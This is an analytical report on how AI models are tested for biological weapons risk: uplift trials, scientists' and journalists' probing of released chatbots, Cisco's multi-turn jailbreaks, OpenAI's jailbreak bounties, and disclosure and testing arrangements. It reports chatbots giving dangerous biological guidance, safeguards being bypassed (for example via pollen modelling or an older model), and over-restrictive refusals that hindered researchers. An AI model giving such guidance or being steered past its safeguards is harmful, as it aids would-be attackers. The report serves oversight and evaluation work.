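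The experts' more specific comments were more accurate. The seven experts who rated ChatGPT agent said that beginners would still need practical skills and that wrong details could set people back by months, which is roughly what happened in the laboratory. The trials are therefore a reason to distrust a high rating for novice uplift, but not to ignore the experts' specific comments.

The trials don't test some of the experts' most serious concerns. Anthropic's upper threshold is about well-resourced teams, and none of the trials since 2025 measured how much a model would help such a team compared with the internet alone. Trials also report averages, whereas a red-teamer looks for the rare answer that could determine whether a capable attacker succeeds. Most biological evaluations are about producing a pathogen, so the operational side of an attack is less well understood, according to Transformer's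 *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The Amazon study is an exception, since its participants also planned how to release the agent.

### Have newer models overtaken the trials?

Hong's participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026. By April, GPT-5.5 was outscoring every expert on SecureBio's virology test. The trial's success rates are therefore out of date as estimates of what a novice could do with current models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case.

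Newer models would probably help most where the old ones gave bad information, such as in choosing DNA sequences and supplies, and less with steps that depend on practice and observation. But higher test scores don't show that novices now succeed more often. The participants already had o3, which had outscored most expert virologists on the same test, and few of them completed the work.

After learning the results, the forecasters expected a repeat of the trial in 2026 to find a success rate of only 7% with models, rising to 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks, so these predictions may be too low. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published, though Reflection says it has begun work on laboratory trials for more capable models. A developer that releases a new model every few months can't wait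 for an eight-week trial and six months of analysis each time, so it will have to keep relying on question sets and red-teamers, and use occasional trials to check how well they predict laboratory results.

### Who ran and paid for the trials

| Trial | Who ran it | Sample in the biological part | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | RAND | 15 teams | Internet only | No significant difference |
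| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | 100 people | Internet only | Small gains, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues | Active Site | 153 people | Internet only | No difference in completing the core tasks, perhaps some help with each |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 people | Internet only | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Amazon and Nemesys Insights | 139 people | Internet only | No material uplift |
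| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Reflection AI, with outside graders | 20 people | Another model | Nearly everyone scored zero |

OpenAI, Amazon and Reflection develop AI models and have an interest in finding little uplift. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, funded the laboratory trial along with two philanthropic organisations, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from several developers helped design and run the trial.

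However, the funders had little room to influence the result. An independent statistician assigned the groups, and the people assessing the samples didn't know who had used a model. The researchers registered their primary endpoint before the trial and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. After the work had ended, they lowered the pass mark for producing the virus because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. They made this change before they could see how it would affect the comparison.

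The study that found the largest effect came from organisations that build and run tests of AI models. SecureBio had written most of the tests, so a large effect also made those tests look more relevant to real risk. But the results didn't all suit whoever ran the trial. RAND, which isn't an AI developer, found no significant difference. Amazon reported, against its own interest, that the model gave material uplift for radiological weapons. The company then added training data, changed its content filters and repeated the test before wider release.

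## Tests after release: scientists, journalists and bug bounties

Once a model is on the market, its developer no longer chooses who tests it. Scientists, journalists and security firms can try the finished product, as can people who mean harm. If they find a serious problem, outsiders usually can't tell whether every earlier test missed it or the developer knew about it and released the model anyway.

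### The scientists who went to the New York Times

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) draws on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists shared with the newspaper. It opens, though, with a pre-release test, for which an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University. According to Relman, one evening in summer 2025 the chatbot explained how to alter a notorious pathogen so that it would resist known treatments, identified a security lapse in a large public transport system, and outlined an attack there. He said the chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it".

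The company added some safeguards after Relman's tests, but he thought they were insufficient. He can't name the company because of a confidentiality agreement, so nobody else can check whether the released product still gives such answers, or whether the company's own staff had seen them before he did.

Readers can learn much more when the tester publishes. Relman's account establishes only that a company heard a warning and responded in part. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an early version of the model, with its classifiers off, rarely refused requests in SecureBio's DNA-screening task. Versions with the full safeguards refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, 2026, and OpenAI sent updated versions a week later. The updated model refused every request on the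 task even without classifiers. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

The other tests in the Times article involved products that the public could already use.

| Tester | Product | Before or after release | Change reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Relman | Undisclosed | Before | Some added safeguards |
| Kevin Esvelt | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | After | Anthropic adjusted Claude's filters for one agricultural threat |
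| An anonymous scientist in the US Midwest | Google's Deep Research | After | Google says its newest models would refuse the request |
| The Times itself | ChatGPT and Claude | After | None |

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has warned about the misuse of synthetic biology for years and has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. In transcripts of his conversations with chatbots, ChatGPT explained how to spread biological material over a US city, and Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock industries. Claude gave him a recipe for a new toxin to sterilise rodents, which he thought a biologist could adapt to people fairly easily. He considered some other conversations too dangerous to share.

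ChatGPT first refused to model dispersal, on the grounds that such modelling would be too easy to repurpose for harm, but then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city. SecureBio had seen GPT-5.5 do the same with the content filters off. Esvelt's transcript suggests that such answers can also reach ordinary users, though it is only one example, and a filter might treat pollen more leniently than a pathogen.

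Anthropic's change to Claude's filters had a gap. When the Times asked about the same agricultural microbe, Claude refused but offered to continue with an older version, which detailed the conditions in which the microbe would destroy the most crops. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the company offers older models on purpose because they are less likely to provide harmful information. In this case the older model discussed the subject that the new filter had blocked, although the policy makes sense in general because a weaker model usually knows less.

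The transcripts show that these failures can happen, but not how often. The scientists chose which conversations to share, and the Times doesn't report how many attempts produced nothing worrying. Some of the conversations were with older models. Google says its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, including the one from the Midwest scientist, who had received 8,000 words of partly inaccurate instructions for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. The Times cites a new report that found Google's latest model worse than its main rivals at refusing high-risk prompts. Both could be true, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still refuse high-risk prompts less often than its competitors.

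### Does public information make an answer harmless?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all told the Times that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google also said its biologists had found that the information in Esvelt's Gemini conversations was publicly available. SFist, a local news site that summarised the article, attributes the claim of public availability to all three companies. In the Times article, OpenAI makes that claim only about the case of a doctor in India, whom police accused of trying to extract the poison ricin after seeking advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. Sanderford argued instead that plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need to act.

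Google's claim that the information was public leaves open whether the chatbot saved the user time or effort, since public information can be accurate. To assess Sanderford's claim that the text was merely plausible, someone has to establish whether it would work. If the toxin in Claude's recipe is really new, nobody could have looked it up, so Anthropic has to argue that the recipe was wrong or incomplete.

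A company cannot support the public-information reply just by finding a published source for every statement in an answer, because the chatbot may also have picked those statements out of thousands of papers and put them in a usable order. SecureBio's virologists thought this ability to combine tasks was one of the main dangers of ChatGPT agent.

A better test would give the same goal to people with the likely user's background and let them search without AI for as long as a determined attacker would. Experts would then compare their best plan with the chatbot's without knowing which was which. If the searchers matched it in an afternoon, the company would be right. If they still fell short after several weeks, the chatbot would have added something, even if every sentence in its answer had a public source. The searchers should get only the goal, not a list of topics to look up, because Relman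 complained that the chatbot supplied questions as well as answers.

A company also needs to define "public" in advance, because ordinary search results now include AI-written summaries, which the doctor in India reportedly used. If the company counts those summaries as public sources, it is partly comparing its chatbot's answers with other AI output.

The Times showed its transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack, because experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. These are informed opinions, but nobody asked the experts to compare the answers with what a person could find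 by searching, and nobody else appears to have done so. Controlled trials do make that comparison, but mostly with novices and mostly for producing a pathogen, so they provide little evidence about Kuhn's concern.

Sceptics' arguments have the same problem. In *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, Pearl (2026) discusses a report that members of the armed group Boko Haram used a chatbot's advice to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used them in an attack. Pearl says a good book on off-road riding would probably have helped them as much. That may be true, but it matters only if they would have found and read such a book.

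Establishing whether an answer would work is even harder. Steph Guerra of RAND explains in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that researchers can't test the whole process because they can't let someone build a biological weapon. They can use harmless substitutes, as the eight-week laboratory trial did, but a new toxin may not have one.

Google could strengthen its case fairly easily by giving the transcripts and its biologists' sources to an outside reviewer. Until it does, its reply is plausible for individual facts but unproven for whole plans. The Times article doesn't prove that the answers were dangerous either. Relman said in September 2026 that scientists had not agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology.

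### The Wall Street Journal: a weakness insiders knew about

On July 25, 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into chatbots and biological weapons. According to Digital Trends, it describes how Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtained potentially dangerous answers. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Cisco tested 15 models from five companies, with success rates from 8% to 88%. The article doesn't say whether all of the attacks concerned biology or who judged the answers.

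Cisco's figure of five turns is the length of a successful conversation, whereas UK AISI's figure of seven hours is the time one of its experts needed to develop a reliable attack on a well-defended system. A five-turn conversation may take hours to prepare and may yield only one answer, so Cisco's result is consistent with a system on which universal jailbreaks are difficult to find.

Even the lowest success rate could matter if people can keep trying. If each attempt independently had an 8% chance of working, ten attempts would succeed at least once 57% of the time. The real figure could be much lower, because an average of 8% might mean that a few requests nearly always work and the rest never do. Accounts that make repeated attempts may also get banned. Still, the calculation fits the view of Amy Chang, Cisco's head of AI threat and security research, that no model can be completely protected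 from a sufficiently persistent user.

According to Digital Trends' account of the investigation, OpenAI's internal tests had shown by 2024 that extended questioning could get increasingly dangerous biological guidance out of ChatGPT. If that is right, Cisco's result was closer to a confirmation than to a new finding for OpenAI, though its staff may not have known the exact conversations that Cisco used. It is unclear from the press accounts whether Anthropic and Google had found a similar weakness.

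OpenAI had a reason to accept some of this risk. Its executives reportedly did not want the models to refuse large numbers of biology questions, because people in public health and drug discovery rely on the answers. Anthropic was stricter, and during a hantavirus outbreak Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. A developer can therefore leave a known weakness in a released model because it thinks the fix would block too much legitimate work, and more testing, internal or external, won't resolve that.

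The Journal's investigation also covers users who had not been asked to test ChatGPT. Hundreds of them reportedly asked it about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in summer 2025. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers accurate enough to be deadly. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users got step-by-step guides that, according to OpenAI employees, a high school biology student could follow. It also reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn even though staff had kept finding problematic answers.

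OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons, which are usually a much smaller threat than contagious pathogens. It is unclear how many users meant harm, though Pearl notes that the Journal's report strongly implies the requests came from real use of the chatbot, not tests.

These conversations are a real-world check on the safeguards that OpenAI tested before release. OpenAI banned the users, but only after they had received their answers. It did not notify the authorities, and US law does not require it to. OpenAI says it refers requests to law enforcement when it considers the danger real and credible.

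The public learned of the 2024 tests and these conversations from a newspaper. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the authorities within seven days, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026).

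### OpenAI's bounties for biological jailbreaks

Since July 2025, OpenAI has offered prizes for universal jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards.

| Announced | Model | Top reward | What wins it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | $25,000 | The first single prompt that gets ten questions answered, starting from a new chat |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | $25,000 | The same, without triggering moderation |
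| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set challenge |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 onwards | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set challenge |

In the first two rounds, OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several different prompts, and said it might pay smaller sums for partial success. The moderation rule, which first appears in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), made the test more realistic.

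OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent on July 9 and doubled the top reward. Access has always been restricted. OpenAI invites testers it trusts and considers applications from people with relevant experience, and all participants must sign a confidentiality agreement. In 2025, the agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding.

Someone outside the programme who finds a biological jailbreak is unlikely to be rewarded for it. OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026, but it excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). One example OpenAI gives is a jailbreak that produces information anyone could easily find with a search engine, so the rules treat the public availability of information as a reason not to count a flaw.

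OpenAI has not reported a winner in any of its bounty announcements and does not appear to have published an award elsewhere. Someone may still have won, since the confidentiality terms could keep a winner silent and OpenAI has not promised to announce one. Anthropic, by contrast, published the results of its public challenge in February 2025.

UK AISI's reports to OpenAI showed that the company's safeguards had serious weaknesses around the time of the first bounty. The lack of a published award in the same period is therefore poor evidence that the safeguards were strong.

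If nobody has won the prize, how much that shows depends on how long people tried. Suppose a skilled tester needs 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak and is equally likely to succeed in every hour. If participants spent 50 hours in total, there would be about a 61% chance that none of them succeeded. If they spent 300 hours, that chance would be only about 5%, so an unclaimed prize would be good evidence that the task takes more than 100 hours on average. OpenAI's announcements don't include the number of participants or the hours they spent.

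The size of the reward affects how hard people try. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000. At that cost, a bounty hunter would need at least a 56% chance of winning $25,000 to break even, but only a 28% chance of winning $50,000. These percentages are rough because FAR.AI's test differs from OpenAI's challenge, but they show why few people might have made a serious attempt when the reward was $25,000. OpenAI doesn't explain why it doubled the reward. It may have had no winners, or it may want more attempts on a more capable model.

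The top prize also doesn't cover partial failures, which was Willison's objection to Anthropic's challenge. OpenAI could learn of such cases through its discretionary awards for partial success, but the public wouldn't necessarily hear about them.

A published award would be much more informative, because OpenAI searches for universal jailbreaks itself. For the GPT-5.6 models, it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a type of AI processor, and said it would continue the search after release. A bounty hunter who still found one would probably have found something the internal team had missed. We couldn't be sure, because OpenAI hasn't said in its announcements whether it pays for methods it already knows about.

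## Who sets the scope of a test and who may publish the result

Participants in OpenAI's bounty programme sign confidentiality agreements, as do the organisations that test its models before release. Contracts like these influence which versions of a model outside testers see, what they may publish and who approves the final text.

### SecureBio's terms

SecureBio has published the principles it follows in every assessment. They build on AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations. People from METR, RAND and SecureBio spoke at the forum's public launch, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. Testers therefore wrote AEF-1 for themselves, and it does not bind developers.

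SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports, but developers decide which versions of their models it gets to test. It asks for one version as close as possible to what customers will use and another without filters or safety training. In its essay on a possible "Bio Mythos" moment, SecureBio complains that access varies between developers and that companies often define the scope of testing themselves. It promises to say in its report if it thinks its access was too limited, which helps readers but comes too late to improve the test.

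SecureBio asks the company to cover its costs for some assessments and takes no money for others. It discloses which, and it never accepts payment that depends on the result. OpenAI likewise promises that the payments it offers don't depend on the result. A tester who wants to be hired again may still become reluctant to offend the company. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could start. No single company could then punish a tester by cutting off its income, but a company could still refuse the tester access to its next model.

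Before SecureBio publishes, the developer can read the report and identify confidential business information for removal, but it may not remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio decides what is too dangerous to publish, using the prompts that BioTIER expects a model to refuse, or advice from academics, civil society and governments. If SecureBio removes anything, it states whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions.

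When public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Its GPT-5.5 report, for example, included criticisms of the model's refusals that OpenAI's summary left out.

### Keeping the questions out of training

If a test's questions get into a model's training data, the model can score well from memory. SecureBio forbids companies to train on any part of its tests. When it runs a private test for a developer, it doesn't share the answers, and it reports only overall scores so that the developer can't work on individual questions. It also adds canary strings to its tests. These are sequences of characters that should appear nowhere else, so anyone who finds one on a public website knows that the file has leaked.

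SecureBio can check whether these rules have worked because it keeps holdout sets of questions that it doesn't share with anyone outside the organization. It regularly runs models on these sets and compares the scores with those on its other questions. A model that does much better on the other questions may have been trained on them.

This check is weak for small tests. Suppose SecureBio held back 30 questions from a set of 96, the size of World-Class Biology, and a model could answer about half of the questions. Its scores on the held-back questions and the other 66 would have to differ by about 22 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A leak that raised one score by ten points would probably go unnoticed, although SecureBio could look for the same pattern across several tests.

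Secrecy also makes SecureBio's mistakes harder to find, because a developer that sees only the total score can't point out that SecureBio marked a correct answer as wrong.

### OpenAI's right of approval

OpenAI reviews its assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy before it approves them. It released excerpts from its contracts in November 2025 but calls them illustrative, so a particular tester's terms may differ.

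Under one excerpt, an assessor may publish its work for research or education if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not publicly released by the date of publication, and any work the assessor created with that version. A more permissive excerpt lifts confidentiality from non-commercial research on publicly released versions, and from most other information after two years.

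OpenAI doesn't release its helpful-only models, so under these terms an assessor who tests one needs permission to publish the results, or may have to wait two years, by which time the model will be obsolete. OpenAI therefore has more control over these results than over results from its finished products, which reveal less about dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI has good reason to check for confidential information, since some assessors read a model's raw reasoning. Its review for accuracy is harder to limit. A wrong number is clearly an error, but calling a model's refusals weak is partly a matter of judgment. The excerpts don't list acceptable reasons for refusing approval or give a deadline for OpenAI's answer. A delay could also matter if the report came out after most people had stopped paying attention to the launch.

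SecureBio's rule that developers can't hide unfavourable findings is compatible with OpenAI's right of approval as long as OpenAI uses that right only to protect secrets and correct errors. It seems to have used it that way with the GPT-5.5 report. But readers can't tell from the approved reports how often OpenAI has refused approval. The contracts also make their own terms confidential, so a tester might not be free to explain why a report never appeared.

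Developers also decide when to involve outsiders. Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm or supplement internal work. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 developers' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the policies used similarly conditional phrases, like "may consider" or "as appropriate", for important decisions, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse.

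### What developers disclosed about their tests in 2025

Epoch AI reviewed eight developers in June 2025. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind's evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's of Llama 4 were less comprehensive. Epoch AI found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had tested for biological risk.

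Epoch AI argued that developers have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. It suggested that readers might trust tests by outsiders such as UK AISI, CAISI, SecureBio and RAND more. However, outsiders had tested less often, and some had not named the models they tested.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard, which all three researchers had helped to write. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and the remaining seven were not met by any.

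Individual tests scored lower than this combined result. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 relevant criteria for one o3 test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. No company gave a sample question, fully explained how it tried to get the best performance from the model, or said concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

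A seemingly minor choice of test format can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% on it while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but a reader had no way of knowing that this version might hide o3's improvement over o1. The change of format probably also explains why OpenAI's human baseline for virology had fallen by the time of GPT-5.5, since SecureBio had measured the lower figure on the harder version.

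Reed and colleagues studied only how developers report question sets, the most standardised part of their testing, and not red-teaming or trials with people. Expert panels have no fixed questions or automatic scores, so they are probably harder to report well.

### Outside testing, company by company

OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have all published accounts of biological testing that involved outsiders.

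| Developer | Outsiders involved | Access | Time | Who published the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SecureBio, Signature Science, FAR.AI, UK AISI and CAISI, among others | From the ordinary product to helpful-only models and the safeguard design | 40 hours for FAR.AI on ChatGPT agent and about 22 for SecureBio's experts on GPT-5.5, but no figure for CAISI | OpenAI, with separate reports by SecureBio |
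| Anthropic | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science and Dyno on capabilities; UK AISI and CAISI on classifiers | Helpful-only Mythos Preview for experts; classifier scores for the institutes | Up to 16 hours for some planning trials, but no figure for the expert panels | Mostly Anthropic |
| Amazon | Nemesys Insights | An unnamed pre-release model | Two days for at least one group | Amazon and Nemesys Insights, in a joint paper |

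OpenAI's account is the easiest to check because SecureBio has published its own. In a survey answer published by Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that assessors had received early checkpoints and final launch candidates of o3, and that the US government institute had tested the model's biological capabilities. Anthropic discloses a lot about its tests but less about who carried them out. Amazon published an unfavourable result on radiological weapons without naming the model, so customers can't tell which product it concerns. Earlier, Amazon (2025) reported external red-teaming separately from internal work in its technical report on the Nova models.

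The evidence above on Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mostly concerns the companies' own tests, or the lack of them. Google DeepMind and xAI have since agreed to let CAISI test their models. The announcement shows that access is possible but contains no biological results. Epoch AI had found nothing about xAI, but the company has since described how Grok 4.6 responds to suspicious test scenarios.

Disclosure has improved in some ways since Epoch AI's review. In April 2026, Anthropic stated how many top ratings from experts would indicate CB-2, the kind of condition Reed and colleagues had found missing. OpenAI has published the thresholds it used to decide that GPT-6 Astra fell short of Critical in biology. But Anthropic then left out the experts' ratings for Mythos 5 and has dropped the section on biological testing with CAISI from its recent system cards.

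OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes that outside assessments disclose the system tested, its tools, the methods used to draw out its capabilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. The list comes from *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026), which appeared a month after the GPT-5.5 card. That card's few sentences on CAISI's biological tests would have fallen well short of the proposal. The list does not include what the developer's own staff already knew.

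NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has set up a working group to make results from biological risk tests easier to compare. It treats the tester's access and the safeguards in use as part of the result. If developers adopted that approach, they would have to explain which version of the model produced each score.

### How selective publication can mislead

Suppose outsiders run 20 tests and find a serious problem in five, or 25%. If a company publishes all 15 reassuring results but only one of the problems, readers will see a problem in one test out of 16, or about 6%. If it instead publishes all five problems because it has fixed them, but only five of the reassuring results, readers will see a problem in half the published tests.

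Companies have a reason to hide embarrassing results, but also to publicise flaws they have fixed, because this shows that they look for problems and respond. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI mainly described weaknesses that they had already addressed or were working on. That was responsible, since details of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker. But readers of such accounts may overestimate how often outsiders find flaws and how often developers fix them.

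Testers have mixed incentives too. A striking finding attracts attention and funding, while a week of failed attacks may not seem worth reporting. But a tester who needs a company's permission to examine its next model has a reason to be lenient.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* cites much worse behaviour in other industries. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. The cases above don't show that any AI developer has done anything similar. But a company can mislead readers without stating anything false, for instance by reporting only tests run with the safeguards on.

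Selective reporting is harder to detect in biology because some details are too dangerous to publish, and a reader can't tell whether a company left something out because it was hazardous or embarrassing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and including a statement from that body in the public report. This would help with the tests a company chooses to report, but the independent body might never hear about tests the company doesn't report.

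A public register could fill that gap. Before each test, the developer or the tester would list who would test which model and when. These details aren't hazardous, and readers could then see when a result had not been published. Medical researchers register clinical trials partly for this reason, and Active Site registered the main outcome of its laboratory trial in advance.

### Attempts to change the terms

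In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. This could give outsiders much better access. An embedded evaluator could record what the internal team had found before an outside test began, which published accounts almost never include. But access would not give evaluators the right to publish, and because they would see more trade secrets than ordinary testers, a company would have more grounds for cutting their reports. A voluntary pledge also gives them no legal power to make the company fix the problems they find.

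Illinois has passed a law that requires audits from 2028. A company can't drop a legal duty as easily as a pledge, so a mandatory audit should give outsiders more dependable access. But it won't necessarily let them publish everything they find or order the company to fix it. A financial auditor can criticise a company's accounts but can't rewrite them. The start date is also late for an industry in which OpenAI alone released at least four flagship models between April and November 2026.

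California can already fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published safety framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. If a company promises only to act "as appropriate", it is hard to show that it broke that promise. The power to impose fines also doesn't by itself let an outside biologist test a model.

Britain announced its AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. The lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of government money. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which carries the government's description of the lab, also lists up to £200 million in company support. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical help.

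The government's description of the lab puts detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments first, and does not mention testing the companies' safeguards. Hindustan Times, however, describes one of the lab's objectives as ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Going by the government's description, the lab's scientists will get access to advanced models mainly to use them for defence. The government did not say that the lab could publish safety findings about the models or make a company fix problems it found. If the lab did begin to test the models, it would be judging companies that had promised up to two-thirds of its initial support.

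Another part of the same package may matter more for testing. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports an extra 120 million euros for the AI Security Institute, though other reports on the package use pounds. The money could pay for more testers, but the institute would still need the companies' consent to access models before release.

SecureBio proposes requiring an independent biological evaluation of any AI model that the US government buys or deploys. Developers that submitted their models for testing and dealt with the risks would also get some protection from lawsuits. This would give outside testers access and developers a reason to fix problems, although a company that didn't sell to the government could still refuse testing. Virginia is studying a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check AI systems and award a seal to those that met safety standards.

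The US government has shown that it can force a sudden change without any of these arrangements. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, officials feared that people could get past its safeguards and use its hacking abilities. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide in response. The department has since lifted the restrictions but can reimpose them. SecureBio objects that officials raised their concerns through back-channel talks, with no established process for deciding when such a step was justified.
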